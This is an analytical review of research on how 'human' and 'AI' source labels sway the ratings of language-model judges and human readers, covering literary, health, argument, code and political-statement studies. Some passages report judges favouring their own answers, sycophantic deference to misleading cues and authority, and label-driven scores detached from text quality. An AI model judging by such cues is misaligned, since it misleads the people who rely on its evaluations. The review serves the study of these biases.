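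Clarity and originality reversed least often, but judges tended to mention them only when they favored the text labeled human. Among pairs that mentioned clarity, 43% did so only under reversed labels, when the AI text, usually the plainer one, had the human label. Only 15% did so just under true labels. Originality came up mostly under true labels, when Queneau's text had the human label.

In a haiku comparison under true labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Queneau's poem for its imagery and did not mention syllables. When the labels were reversed, it chose Mistral Nemo's poem for following the 5-7-5 syllable pattern more closely, although that poem has four lines and breaks the pattern. Wright's translation of Queneau follows it exactly.

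Two researchers coded 98 of the pairs by hand as a check. They agreed closely on which text a criterion favoured, but much less on whether an explanation appealed to originality or natural voice, so the figures for those two criteria are less reliable. The coding did not record whether judges mentioned the label, so it cannot show how often they acknowledged it.

The reversals are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they are closely tied to the flipped choices. At least one criterion reversed in 96% of the pairs where the choice flipped, compared with about 1% of the others. The judges again explained their choices after making them, so a judge that changed its choice had to give reasons for the new one. The coding therefore shows how readily a judge can argue for either text, but it does not show that the label changed the judge's standards and that the new standards changed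 its choice.

### How much of the flip rate is noise

Some of the 32.5% would have flipped even if the labels had stayed the same. Haverals and Martin repeated runs only in the first study, where they report an average consistency of 0.78. A comparison scores 1 if all three runs agree and 0.33 if they split two to one. Two runs picked at random from a split agree one time in three, so the average score is the chance that two runs of the same prompt agree. Two such runs therefore produced different choices 22% of the time.

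The two studies ran at different temperatures, so it would be wrong to treat 22 of the 32.5 points as noise. The first study used temperature 0.7. The second, which produced the flip rate, used temperature 0 and asked for each verdict only once, so its own noise rate is unknown. Other judges showed noise rates of up to about 10% at temperature 0, but on different tasks.

With a flip rate of 32.5% and a net shift of 25.8 points, about 29 of every 100 choices moved towards the human label and about 3 moved away from it. If chance flips split evenly between the two directions, they make up about 7 of the 32.5 points, so most of the flips followed the labels. Text order may also have caused some flips. Haverals and Martin randomised the order across conditions, so some pairs may have differed in order as well as in labels, and a judge that favours the first text could flip for that reason.

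### One famous book

All the human texts in both studies are one author's retellings of a single anecdote, translated by one person. The book, *Exercises in Style*, is well known, and the translation may have been in the models' training data. Haverals and Martin checked whether familiarity with the book affected the human participants' results. About a third had at least heard of it, and excluding them left the shift almost unchanged at 13.4 points. There was no equivalent check for the models.

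The prompt may also have encouraged the models to favour Queneau, because it names him as the author of the original story and asks which version "more authentically embodies the essence" of the style. A model familiar with the book could link even a plain "Human-authored" label to Queneau and reasonably treat his version as the authentic one. A prompt that asked which text was better written, without naming anyone, might produce a smaller shift.

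The judge models are also old by now. The first study ran between April and June 2025 on models such as GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. The September 2026 revision uses newer models to code the explanations, but not as judges.

A smaller study in Italian doesn't use a famous author's text, but its judges are also older models. Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, had ChatGPT write three children's stories in the manner of Roald Dahl. They told GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B that the author was a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Each model scored every story 100 times under each label, for a total of 3,600 completed questionnaires. The table gives some of the average scores.

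| Question | Human | AI | Human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful (1 to 7) | 5.34 | 4.92 | 5.25 |
| Exciting (1 to 7) | 3.21 | 2.55 | 3.14 |
| Boring (1 to 7) | 1.17 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| Should be taught in schools (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 3.64 | 3.90 |
| Could win a literary prize (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 2.35 | 2.71 |

Stories scored higher under the human label than under the AI label on every one of these questions, so the preference for human authors doesn't depend on Queneau or on forcing the judge to choose between two texts. The effect on ratings of a story's beauty was modest, at 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. Relative to the scale, the effect was largest for the chance of winning a prize. Answering that question partly involves predicting how human juries will decide, so a judge that predicts they will reject AI work could give a lower answer without rating the story itself lower.

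Text labeled as jointly written by a human and an AI scored almost as well for beauty and excitement as text labeled as human-written, but about halfway between the human and AI labels for the prize. Ratings of the reading experience seem to have depended more on whether a human took part than on whether an AI did.

The labels' effect varied widely between judges, which the averages don't show. On the prize question, the human label raised Gemini's ratings by 1.65 points and Llama's by 0.32. For beauty, it raised Gemini's ratings by 0.93 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.09. The labels had little effect on answers to yes-or-no questions about the stories' content. For example, judges reported violence in 33.0% of answers under the human label and 30.7% under the AI label. Rospocher and colleagues suggest that such questions leave less room for opinion, though a yes-or-no format would also hide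 small changes.

The study has no blind condition, so it can't separate a bonus for humans from a penalty for AI. The questionnaire also repeated the author label three times, which may have made it unusually prominent. Three stories by the same AI writer are a small sample of literature, although 100 runs give a precise average for one model on one story.

### Whether the models learned the bias from people

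Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a human prejudice during training, and propose two ways this could have happened. The words "AI-generated" may often appear near criticism in the human writing that models learn from. Developers then train the models on human preferences between answers, which may teach them to treat human judgement as the standard.

People are prejudiced against writing they believe is by AI. Haverals and Martin's own participants showed a 13.7-point shift, and PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes five experiments in which readers rated ChatGPT's poems and stories lower when they believed a machine had written them. This held for poetry and prose, and for human, animal and robot characters. Models from eight companies are biased in the same direction. Learning from similar human writing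 would explain why they share this bias.

But the fact that labels shift people's and models' judgments in the same direction is weak evidence of a shared cause. Haverals and Martin did not examine any training data or compare models at different stages of training. Their case would be stronger if people and models matched more closely, for example if the labels had the largest effects on the same styles in both groups. The correlation across the 30 styles, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.4, but the human results for individual styles are so noisy that the true correlation could be much higher.

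Copying alone would not make the prejudice larger, so the idea that models amplify it also needs a separate explanation. Models do not always react more strongly than people, either. Source labels swayed people more than models on faulty arguments.

Two 2026 papers give indirect evidence about which stage of training matters. Both compare base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions later tuned to follow instructions and human preferences. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measures how often a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, changes a model's choice. In four of five model families, the base model changed its choice only 0.2% to 4% as often as the tuned one. The base models contained a faint internal trace of the bias, which tuning made three to five times stronger.

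*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly finds that the parts of a model that carry a stated opinion through to its answer already existed in the base model, and that tuning more than doubled the effect of the strongest of them.

Neither paper tested author labels, but if such labels work like these cues, tuning may determine how strongly a model responds to them. That alone would not explain why the response favours humans. The first paper does not rule out that tuning makes models use everything in their prompts more, which would strengthen a label's effect without adding prejudice. The preference for humans could then come from the original training text, the later preference data, or a sensible guess that Queneau is the better stylist. Running Haverals and Martin's label swap on a base model and its tuned version would show whether the preference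 appears before tuning or only after.

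## Health answers, and whether trusting a label can be reasonable

Literary style is partly a matter of taste, but health advice can be wrong in ways an ordinary reader can't detect, so a label naming the source might be useful. *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human and AI labels change the trust that people and language models place in health answers.

One study used a set of 150 health questions and answers. Health professionals wrote one group of answers, and GPT-4o wrote another of similar length and format. Each answer could appear with a human label or an AI label. Forty people rated 12 answers each while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. No one saw the same answer under both labels. Eight models did the same task at temperature 0: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Qwen3-235B and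 DeepSeek-V3.2.

People and models rated their agreement with 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Some statements were directly about trust ("I trust this information"), and others were about the writing ("I can read the information easily"). The trust score is the average of the 13 ratings. The table gives the people's scores.

| Actual source | Human label | AI label | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
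| Health professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 | 3.85 |
| Both sources | 3.80 | 3.67 | |

The human label raised trust by 0.13 points, about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. The increase was about the same for the model's answers as for the professionals'. The actual source made a larger difference, with the language model's answers scoring 0.23 points higher.

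All eight models reacted in the same direction, giving answers higher scores under the human label than under the AI label. Most of the differences were statistically significant. All eight also rated GPT-4o's answers above those by professionals, whatever the label. The paper plots these scores but doesn't list them, so the direction of the models' label effect is clearer than its size. Statistical significance is little guide to size here, because a tiny shift can be significant if it recurs across many answers.

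The labels on the laboratory screen read "Human Professionals" and "Artificial Intelligence". Because the human label also indicated expertise, some of people's 0.13-point preference for it may come from favoring experts over non-experts.

### Statistics from two different experiments

*Label Effects* gives two sets of test results for the same 40 people, and they don't match.

| Effect on people's trust | In the text | In the results table |
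|---|---|---|
| Label | *p* < 0.001, effect size 0.39 | *p* = 0.01, effect size 0.23 |
| Actual source | *p* = 0.024 | *p* < 0.001, effect size 0.35 |

An earlier paper that shares two authors with *Label Effects* explains the mismatch. *Understanding trust toward human versus AI-generated health information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. The laboratory study has the same averages and mix of participants as the one in *Label Effects*. The statistics in the text of *Label Effects* match the survey, while those in its table match the laboratory study. The correct figures for the 40 people are therefore the table's, which are weaker for the label (*p* = 0.01, effect size 0.23).

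The mix-up also affects the conclusion in *Label Effects* that the actual source had a smaller effect than the label. This was true in the survey, where the label changed trust by 0.22 points and the source by 0.08, but in the laboratory the source had the larger effect. The second sample still strengthens the basic finding, since both groups trusted the human label more.

The two papers also give different descriptions of the materials. The earlier one describes 75 questions from a different collection, with answers by GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o. The larger number may come from counting two answers to each of the 75 questions, which would make 150 pairs.

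### Attention, uncertainty and a blank label

Sun, Wu and colleagues also looked for signs of the label's influence during the judgment, using eye movements in people. They report that people looked more at the label when the answer was labeled human and more at the answer when it was labeled AI, as if the AI label made them check the content.

The fuller analysis by Sun, Ma and colleagues supports only part of this. It covers 38 people, after excluding two with poor tracking data. After correcting for multiple tests, people's fixations on the label were still significantly longer on answers labelled human (*p* = 0.017). Pairwise comparisons show the extra attention to answers labelled AI, but the label's coefficient in the main regression was far from significant (*p* = 0.91).

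The first measure for the models was attention. Each time a language model produces a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which control how much information it draws from each. The researchers took the weights from the last layer of six open-weight models as they gave their ratings, then averaged them separately over the tokens in the label and the tokens in the answer.

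Suppose a 10-token label receives 4% of the attention and a 200-token answer receives 40%. The label gets 0.4% per token and the answer 0.2%, a ratio of 2. The paper reports the logarithm of this ratio, here about 0.69, and treats any value above zero as a sign that the label dominates. "Label-dominant" therefore means only that an average label token gets more attention than an average answer token. In this example, the answer still receives ten times as much attention in total.

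All six models had ratios above 1 under both labels, and the label received more attention when it was "human." This difference was larger in the bigger models of a family.

The second measure was uncertainty. Before choosing a mark, the model gives each of the five possible marks a probability, *p*. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ *p* log *p*, is zero if one mark has all the probability and about 1.61 if all five are equally likely. A 90–10 split between two marks gives 0.33, and an even split gives 0.69. Entropy was generally higher under the AI label, so the models' choice of mark was less certain.

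A placebo label then replaced the words for human or AI with "[TAG]", in the same position and format. Scores under the placebo were closer to those under the human label, and so was entropy. This suggests that the AI label lowered trust more than the human label raised it. (The placebo isn't quite a blind condition, since a judge still sees that a source line exists.)

The meaningless placebo tag often drew the most attention of the three labels, yet scores under it stayed close to those under the human label. High attention to a label is therefore a poor guide to how much its meaning affects the score.

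There are other reasons to treat both measures as correlates. The label comes before the answer in the prompt, so by the last layer the model has mixed information from the label into its representation of the answer, and weight on the answer's tokens can carry the label's influence too. Entropy may result from the score. If the AI label pulls a clear 4 down to somewhere between 3 and 4, the model will split its probability between two marks and entropy will rise, even if uncertainty played no part in lowering the score. Sun, Wu and colleagues say that these signals don't establish a causal explanation.

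### Changing the model's internal activity

To test causation, researchers have to alter something inside the model and see whether the output changes. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, ran such a test on trivia questions. They added a note that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer, then calculated the average change this caused in the model's internal activity. That average change is a direction that researchers can add to the activity or remove from it.

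In three model families, removing the direction reduced agreement with the wrong source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points. Removing a similar direction for claims by the user changed that agreement much less. Adding a source direction also changed answers when the prompt contained no note. At the strongest setting, it made OLMo-3.1 switch to the wrong answer on 58.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

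Gemma 4 was an exception, because its direction tracked whether the prompt contained an endorsement, but changing the direction did not reliably change the answers. The attention and entropy figures in *Label Effects* could likewise reflect the label without affecting the score. Researchers could test this by removing the difference in a model's activity between the human and AI labels while it rates a health answer, and checking whether the gap in trust closes.

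The method may not transfer easily to health questions. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three smaller models medical questions with wrong hints attributed to people of varying expertise. The models followed the hints more as the stated authority rose, but an intervention based on an average direction did little to restore the right answers.

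### When a label is evidence

A judge that trusts a doctor's answer more than a chatbot's may be reasoning well. Nobody can check every claim in a health answer just by reading it, and the author's training and record are evidence about the claims left unchecked. The case for considering the label is strongest when the judge is asked about trust, because trust depends on more than the text. One respondent in Sun, Ma and colleagues' survey trusted professionals more because they have "moral and professional obligations" not to misinform.

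Some arithmetic makes the argument precise. Suppose past human answers had an average quality of 7 and past AI answers an average of 6, with a variance of 1 in each group. The judge reads a new answer and puts it at 6.5, but its reading contains some random error. If quality and error both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × group average + (1 − *w*) × reading

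The weight *w* on the group average is the variance of the error divided by the sum of that variance and the group's variance. The less accurately a judge reads, the more it should rely on the group average rather than its own reading.

| Variance of reading error | *w* | Estimate with human label | Estimate with AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
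| 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

So a label effect can be reasonable, because the same text can deserve different estimates when the judge has different information about its source. But the label should matter less as the judge gets better at reading the text, and not at all once the judge can verify everything.

Some evidence fits this pattern. In *Label Over Logic?*, source labels barely changed models' ratings of faulty arguments, whose flaws can be found in the text. Labels changed models' choices a great deal in Haverals and Martin's literary comparisons, where little can settle which choice is right. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), a source's track record influenced some models much more than others, but the stronger models returned to near-perfect accuracy once they received trusted verification of the disputed fact.

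Other findings suggest that models don't discount outside information enough when they can solve a problem without it. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), the same evidence can help a model on problems that are hard for it and hurt it on problems it can already solve. A suggested answer can even control a model's final answer after the model has checked and explicitly rejected it.

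The 13 statements in *Label Effects* offer a way to test the argument. Knowing who wrote an answer might reasonably change a judge's rating of its reliability, but should hardly change the rating of how easy it is to read, because the judge has just read it. If the label moved both kinds of rating equally, that would look more like a general halo effect than an inference about hidden errors. The paper averages all 13 statements, so its main results can't separate the two kinds of rating.

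### The label must be reliable and the difference real

The worked example assumes the label is true. Suppose instead that it is right only 80% of the time and human and AI answers are equally common. With a reading error of variance 1, the two estimates become 6.65 and 6.35, and the justified label effect falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the label is right only half the time, it carries no information and the effect should be zero.

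The labels in these experiments were accurate about half the time, because the researchers paired each label with answers from each source. The participants didn't know this, and a model that sees one prompt at a time can't work it out, so both could reasonably have assumed that the labels were honest. That assumption is harder to justify for a judge in real use if the author supplies the label and gains from a higher score.

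The example also assumes that human answers are better. If past AI answers averaged 7 and human ones 6, the same calculation would give answers labeled as AI the higher estimate. All eight models and the human raters scored the AI-written answers above the professionals' answers, so a judge that learned from its own ratings would have trusted the AI label more. Instead, the judges gave the same answer a lower score when it was labeled as AI than when it was labeled as human.

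This reply is good but not decisive. If AI answers read well but contain more hidden mistakes, a judge that marks them down may be correcting for how convincing they sound. Ruling this out would require measuring which answers were more accurate, which *Label Effects* doesn't do. Its expert reviewers checked the GPT-4o answers for relevance, length and format. Only two of the 40 participants worked in health or medicine.

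The models' ratings are not ground truth either. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges' preference for AI-written clinical answers depended largely on length and wording. Long answers still scored well when the experimenters paired them with unrelated questions. The answers in *Label Effects* are similar in length, which reduces that problem but doesn't remove differences in style.

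In Ansari and colleagues' own experiment, eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to 620 clinical questions without seeing who wrote them. On average, each model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. GPT-4o may likewise have favoured its own health answers in *Label Effects*, though that wouldn't explain why the Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek models also preferred them.

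### Whether models trust sources in proportion

Even if a label deserves some weight, a judge can give it too much or too little. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured this by stating a source's accuracy in the prompt. Two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, answered four-option multiple-choice questions after reading which option the source favoured.

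Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the correct weight for the predictor's suggestion. If the predictor is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its suggestion should multiply the odds of that option by 3*r*/(1 − *r*). At an accuracy of 25%, which is pure guessing, the factor is 1, so the suggestion should change nothing. Below 25%, the suggestion should make the option less likely.

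Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the factor 361-fold. The average increase, converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, was about 4.3-fold for Qwen and 1.5-fold for Gemma. Both models moved towards the suggested option when the predictor was no better than chance, and even when its stated accuracy was zero. They gave bad sources too much weight and adjusted too little for differences between sources.

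This is the clearest evidence against the general claim that label effects are sound reasoning, because the prompt stated exactly how much trust was justified. The evidence comes from very small models answering multiple-choice questions, and larger models judging whole texts may be better calibrated. A similar test for judges would state how often the labels are correct and how past human and AI answers have compared, then check whether the label effect changes by the right amount.

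### Learning to rely on labels from human preferences

Sun, Wu and colleagues cautiously suggest that models may learn to rely on labels through training on human preferences. The people who judge answers for that training may themselves use the source as a shortcut.

The experiment is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it. Sun, Wu and colleagues examined two versions of Qwen3-30B and called one the base version. But the model they list, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had already been trained further after pretraining, so the comparison can't show what such training adds.

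The proposed mechanism also has a gap. In preference training, people usually compare two model answers without author labels, so they can't reward an answer for being labeled human. Models would have to learn to favor human labels indirectly, for example because people prefer answers that defer to experts or accept claims in the prompt.

One study points to a stage before preference training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy*, measured how often misleading cues overturned OLMo-2's correct answers at different stages of its training. The rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% when the model learned to imitate example answers, before it saw any preference data. The study covers only one model family, and the cues weren't author labels. The example answers may also have come from other models that had already been trained on preferences.

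Pretraining could matter even more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) finds that models' cognitive biases depend mainly on pretraining and much less on later instruction tuning. Both findings could be right if pretraining sets the direction of a bias and later training sets its strength.

Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily remove biases from pretraining, either. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on different base models. They favoured different values, and in some cases the differences persisted even after training on 100,000 preferences. A bias against the AI label could survive in the same way, even if no human rater had expressed it.

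A small experiment by Guo and colleagues shows how rewards can create unjustified trust. They trained a simple model on artificial questions with hints from two sources, only one of which was informative. They then rewarded the model equally for following either source. By the end, it followed the uninformative source too, though less than the informative one. Human raters could have the same effect if they reward answers that agree with a stated source without checking whether the source is reliable, but Guo and colleagues lacked the training records to test this in real language models.

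## Faulty arguments, where labels barely moved the models

A reader needs no outside knowledge to see that an argument's conclusion doesn't follow from its reasons. If labels should count for less when a judge can check the text directly, they should have little effect on faulty arguments. *Label Over Logic?*, by Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, used such arguments to compare 505 people with three models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

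The study used 48 news stories, each with one sound reader comment and one that contained a fallacy. In one faulty comment, the writer argues that fear of snakes has long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. This is an appeal to tradition, which treats the age of a custom as evidence that it is right. Fear may well have saved lives, but learning which snakes are venomous might save more, so the custom's age doesn't show that people should keep it. Other comments contained slippery slopes, hasty generalisations and five more types of fallacy.

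Each person rated the logic of 32 comments, half of them faulty, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four groups each read a different label for the source of all the comments: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group read nothing about the source. People had in fact written all the comments with AI assistance. The models got the same instructions and rated the comments under all five conditions, three times each at temperature 0. The table gives the average ratings, with the three models combined.

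| Judges and comments | Human | Human with AI help | No label | AI with human help | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, faulty comments | 3.35 | 3.37 | 2.40 | 2.59 | 2.53 |
| People, sound comments | 3.77 | 3.86 | 3.87 | 3.88 | 3.81 |
| Models, faulty comments | 2.49 | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.36 | 2.35 |
| Models, sound comments | 3.39 | 3.30 | 3.38 | 3.18 | 3.12 |

People rated faulty comments roughly 0.8 to 1 point higher when they believed a human had written them or led the writing, but the labels hardly changed their ratings of sound comments. People who saw either human-led label also finished about three minutes sooner, which Nahar and colleagues interpret as a sign of less careful reading. Faulty comments scored 0.82 points higher with the human label than with the AI label. This difference is about six times the 0.13 points that the human label added to people's trust in health answers,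 also on a five-point scale. The result was almost the same among the 415 people who correctly recalled their label.

The label had a small overall effect on the models' evaluations (*p* < 0.001). After a correction for multiple comparisons, no model's evaluations differed significantly between any two labels, and the label's effect did not depend significantly on whether the comment was faulty. Nahar and colleagues conclude that the models were largely stable across labels.

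The models' average ratings of faulty comments were still highest with the human label or no label, and they fell as the label gave AI a larger role in the writing. Compared with no label, the AI label lowered ratings by about 0.16 points, while the human label raised them by only 0.04. People, by contrast, rated faulty comments higher with the human label but no lower with the AI label. On sound comments, the labels affected the models more than people. The models rated these comments 0.27 points higher with the human label than with the AI label, while people rated them 0.04 points lower.

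### Other prompts and open-weight models

Nahar and colleagues repeated the model test with two other prompts, one telling the model to analyse the comment step by step and the other telling it to act as an expert in logic. Comments labelled as human scored higher than the same comments labelled as AI in all 18 combinations of three prompts, three models and two kinds of comment, by 0.04 to 0.33 points. The 18 results are not independent, because they share comments and models, but random noise would rarely favour the same label every time.

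The only significant difference between labels was that Claude, when given the step-by-step prompt, rated sound comments higher without a label than with the AI label. The paper's text gives the two averages as 3.21 and 2.94, but its table lists those figures under the ordinary prompt. The table lists 2.92 and 2.35 for the step-by-step prompt, a gap of 0.57 points instead of 0.27.

The researchers also tested two small open-weight models, Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and report that labels had little effect on them. But their figures measure the models' confidence in their ratings, not the ratings themselves, so this test adds little evidence about how labels affect judgments of logic.

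### What the model test could have missed

A non-significant result is consistent with the label having no effect, but it may be just as consistent with a modest effect, particularly when there are few comments to compare.

Nahar and colleagues calculated in advance how many people they needed, but they report no such calculation for the models. Their published averages and overall test allow a rough one. With 48 comments per label for each model and kind of comment, the standard error of the gap between two labels is about 0.11 points. After correction for the ten possible comparisons among five labels, a gap must reach about 0.3 points to be significant. The test would detect a true gap of 0.4 about 80% of the time and a true gap of 0.2 about 20% of the time. The real threshold may have been slightly higher, since Claude's gap of 0.33 between the human and AI labels on sound comments was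 not significant.

Combining the models and both kinds of comment gives 288 ratings per label and cuts the standard error to about 0.05 points. On average, comments scored 0.20 points higher with the human label than with the AI label. That difference is more than four standard errors, so the overall test could detect an effect that no single comparison could. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.29 points, though it should probably be wider because the three models rated the same comments.

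The effect on the models is therefore probably small rather than zero. The data rule out an effect on faulty comments as large as the one in people, so the paper's main comparison holds. To show that the effect is negligible, researchers would need to choose the smallest gap that matters and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it. A gap of 0.2 points might not matter for rough feedback on an argument, but it could change the order of closely ranked candidates.

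Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, naming a person, an AI model or nobody as the source. With 152 runs for each combination, Popov could reliably detect average differences as small as 0.02 to 0.04 points. Compared with a person's name or no name, an AI name lowered the mark by 0.09 points with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude. In a second test on 90 AI-written texts, all three models gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human names.

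Small averages can hide larger effects on individual texts. In the first test, an AI name lowered Claude's mark for one document by 0.15 points and raised its mark for another by 0.23. The largest difference between two filenames on the same document was 0.85 points, also from Claude, which is nearly half the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring documents. A high flip rate can likewise accompany a small net shift. Nahar and colleagues report averages over 48 comments, which would not reveal such effects on individual comments.

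### Computer code, which either works or doesn't

Code can be judged more strictly than an argument, because running a program can show that it fails. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) asked six models whether programs correctly solved contest problems. The study used 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages, and added a one-line comment implying that an expert or a beginner had written the code.

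The expert comment had little effect. It changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points in the main results, and not always in the expert's favour. The beginner comment changed accuracy by an average of 5.6 points. In 95% of comparisons, it made judges more likely to call a program wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 67.2% of correct JavaScript programs without the beginner comment and 48.4% with it.

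A right answer therefore offers limited protection against labels if the judge can't reliably find it. Claude rejected a third of those correct programs even before the researchers added a comment. Moon and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before judging Python programs. This cut the beginner comment's effect from about 4 points to less than 1, but the expert comment's average effect hardly changed. A comment about the code instead of its author, which read "correct code", had a much larger effect, raising one model's acceptance of correct programs by up to 34 points.

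In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect solution. When two small Qwen models were told that one solution came from their own model family, their accuracy changed by 0 to 5.5 points, in no consistent direction. This is weak evidence for a small effect, because one of the models gave a usable verdict in only about 44% of cases. The paper also reports results for a GPT judge, but the changes in that judge's overall accuracy match Qwen3-4B's to the second decimal place. Two different models would not produce such a match, so those results are best ignored.

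### Why literary judgments moved more

Nahar and colleagues used mostly newer models and plainer labels than the literary experiments that found large effects. Unlike in those experiments, the judges scored one text at a time, and the texts had flaws that a reader could check.

The use of newer models can't fully explain the difference, because both kinds of experiment included Gemini 2.5 Flash. Marioriyad and colleagues found that it shifted by 22 points towards stories with a human label. When it rated news comments, the human label raised its ratings by only 0.12 to 0.21 points.

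Label wording probably explains only part of the difference, since Haverals and Martin's plain labels still shifted choices by about 23 points. It is harder to tell how much the meaning of a human label depends on the task. Human authorship may seem like a recommendation for a sonnet but not for an argument, because an anonymous commenter has no special authority on logic.

The scoring format could account for much more. Suppose a human label adds 0.2 points to a text's mark compared with an AI label. In a paired choice, swapping the labels moves this advantage from one text to the other. If the differences between the two texts' unlabelled marks are normally distributed around zero, the net shift in choices depends on how closely matched the pairs are.

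| Standard deviation of the differences | Text chosen with human label | Text chosen with AI label | Net shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 34% | 31 points |
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| 2 | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

Biases of the same strength could therefore have produced both the 0.2-point shift in the fallacy test and the roughly 25-point shift in Haverals and Martin's tests.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when they compared the formats directly in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, though they tested distracting features rather than source labels. Adding these features to answers flipped paired preferences in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for absolute scores. Single-text scores for stories also moved modestly in Rospocher and colleagues' study, where the human label raised ratings of beauty by 7% of the scale's range, compared with 5% for the logic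 ratings. Scoring texts one at a time doesn't remove label effects, however. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels systematically shifted scores on an open-ended storytelling task.

The evidence that a checkable standard makes models less sensitive to labels is mixed. In Marioriyad and colleagues' study, the human label affected two judges less on factual answers than on stories, with the same format and label wording, but affected a third about equally on both. Effects can also be small without a checkable standard. Popov found average effects of only 1% to 2% of the scale on writing quality, which has no right answer. And a checkable standard doesn't always prevent label effects, since labels changed models' choices on the lipogram even though anyone could check the rule.

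Logic is also not fully checkable. Expert annotators often disagree about the fallacies in the collection that Nahar and colleagues used, and no rule determines whether a weak argument deserves a 2 or a 3. A more direct test would ask the same models to choose between two equally faulty comments, one labelled human and the other AI. If the models chose the comment labelled human much more often, the scoring format would explain much of the apparent stability. If they showed little preference, the checkable flaws would be a more likely explanation.

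## Political statements attributed to people from different countries

In the fallacy test, judges assessed whether an argument was logical. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked judges whether they agreed with political statements, and varied the country the author supposedly came from.

The study, published in *Science Advances*, used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Each model first responded to prompts for "the right position to hold" on 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates, media freedom and the war in Ukraine, writing 50 short statements on each.

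Each model then rated all 4,800 statements under ten conditions, which gave 192,000 ratings. In the blind condition, the prompt didn't identify a source. In the others, it attributed the text to "a person", a person from China, France or the US, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models. When the prompt named a model, it also gave the model's country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China". For each statement, the model returned a number from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and a very short explanation.

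### Agreement and quality

Agreement measures whether the judge endorses a position, not the quality of the text. A reader can reject a well-argued statement, so lower agreement with statements attributed to a Chinese author doesn't show that the judge would give that author's essay a lower mark.

The publicity for the study blurs this distinction. In the University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, Germani says that the less favourable judgments appeared "even when the argument was logical and well-written", but the judges never rated logic or writing. A longer version of the release, AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias*, advises users to have models score evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments separately. That would come closer to measuring quality, but the study didn't test such a prompt.

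### Small effects of human and AI labels

The study's preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that average agreement in the blind condition was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer, and usually around 95%. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the idea that models from different countries hold opposing ideologies.

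However, the statements may have been easy to agree with because models wrote them as the right position to hold. The scores were also so close to the maximum that a label had little room to raise them, so the study could detect drops much more easily than gains. The main exception to the high agreement was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek's average agreement was 91.7% with its own statements and 56.3% with Grok 2's.

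Labels that named no country had little effect. The table compares the effects of the plain "LLM" label and the "a person from China" label on three topics in international relations (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza). The figures are changes from the blind condition, in percentage points.

| Judge | "LLM", all topics | "A person from China", international relations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −0.53 | −24.43 |
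| Grok 2 | −0.34 | −14.22 |
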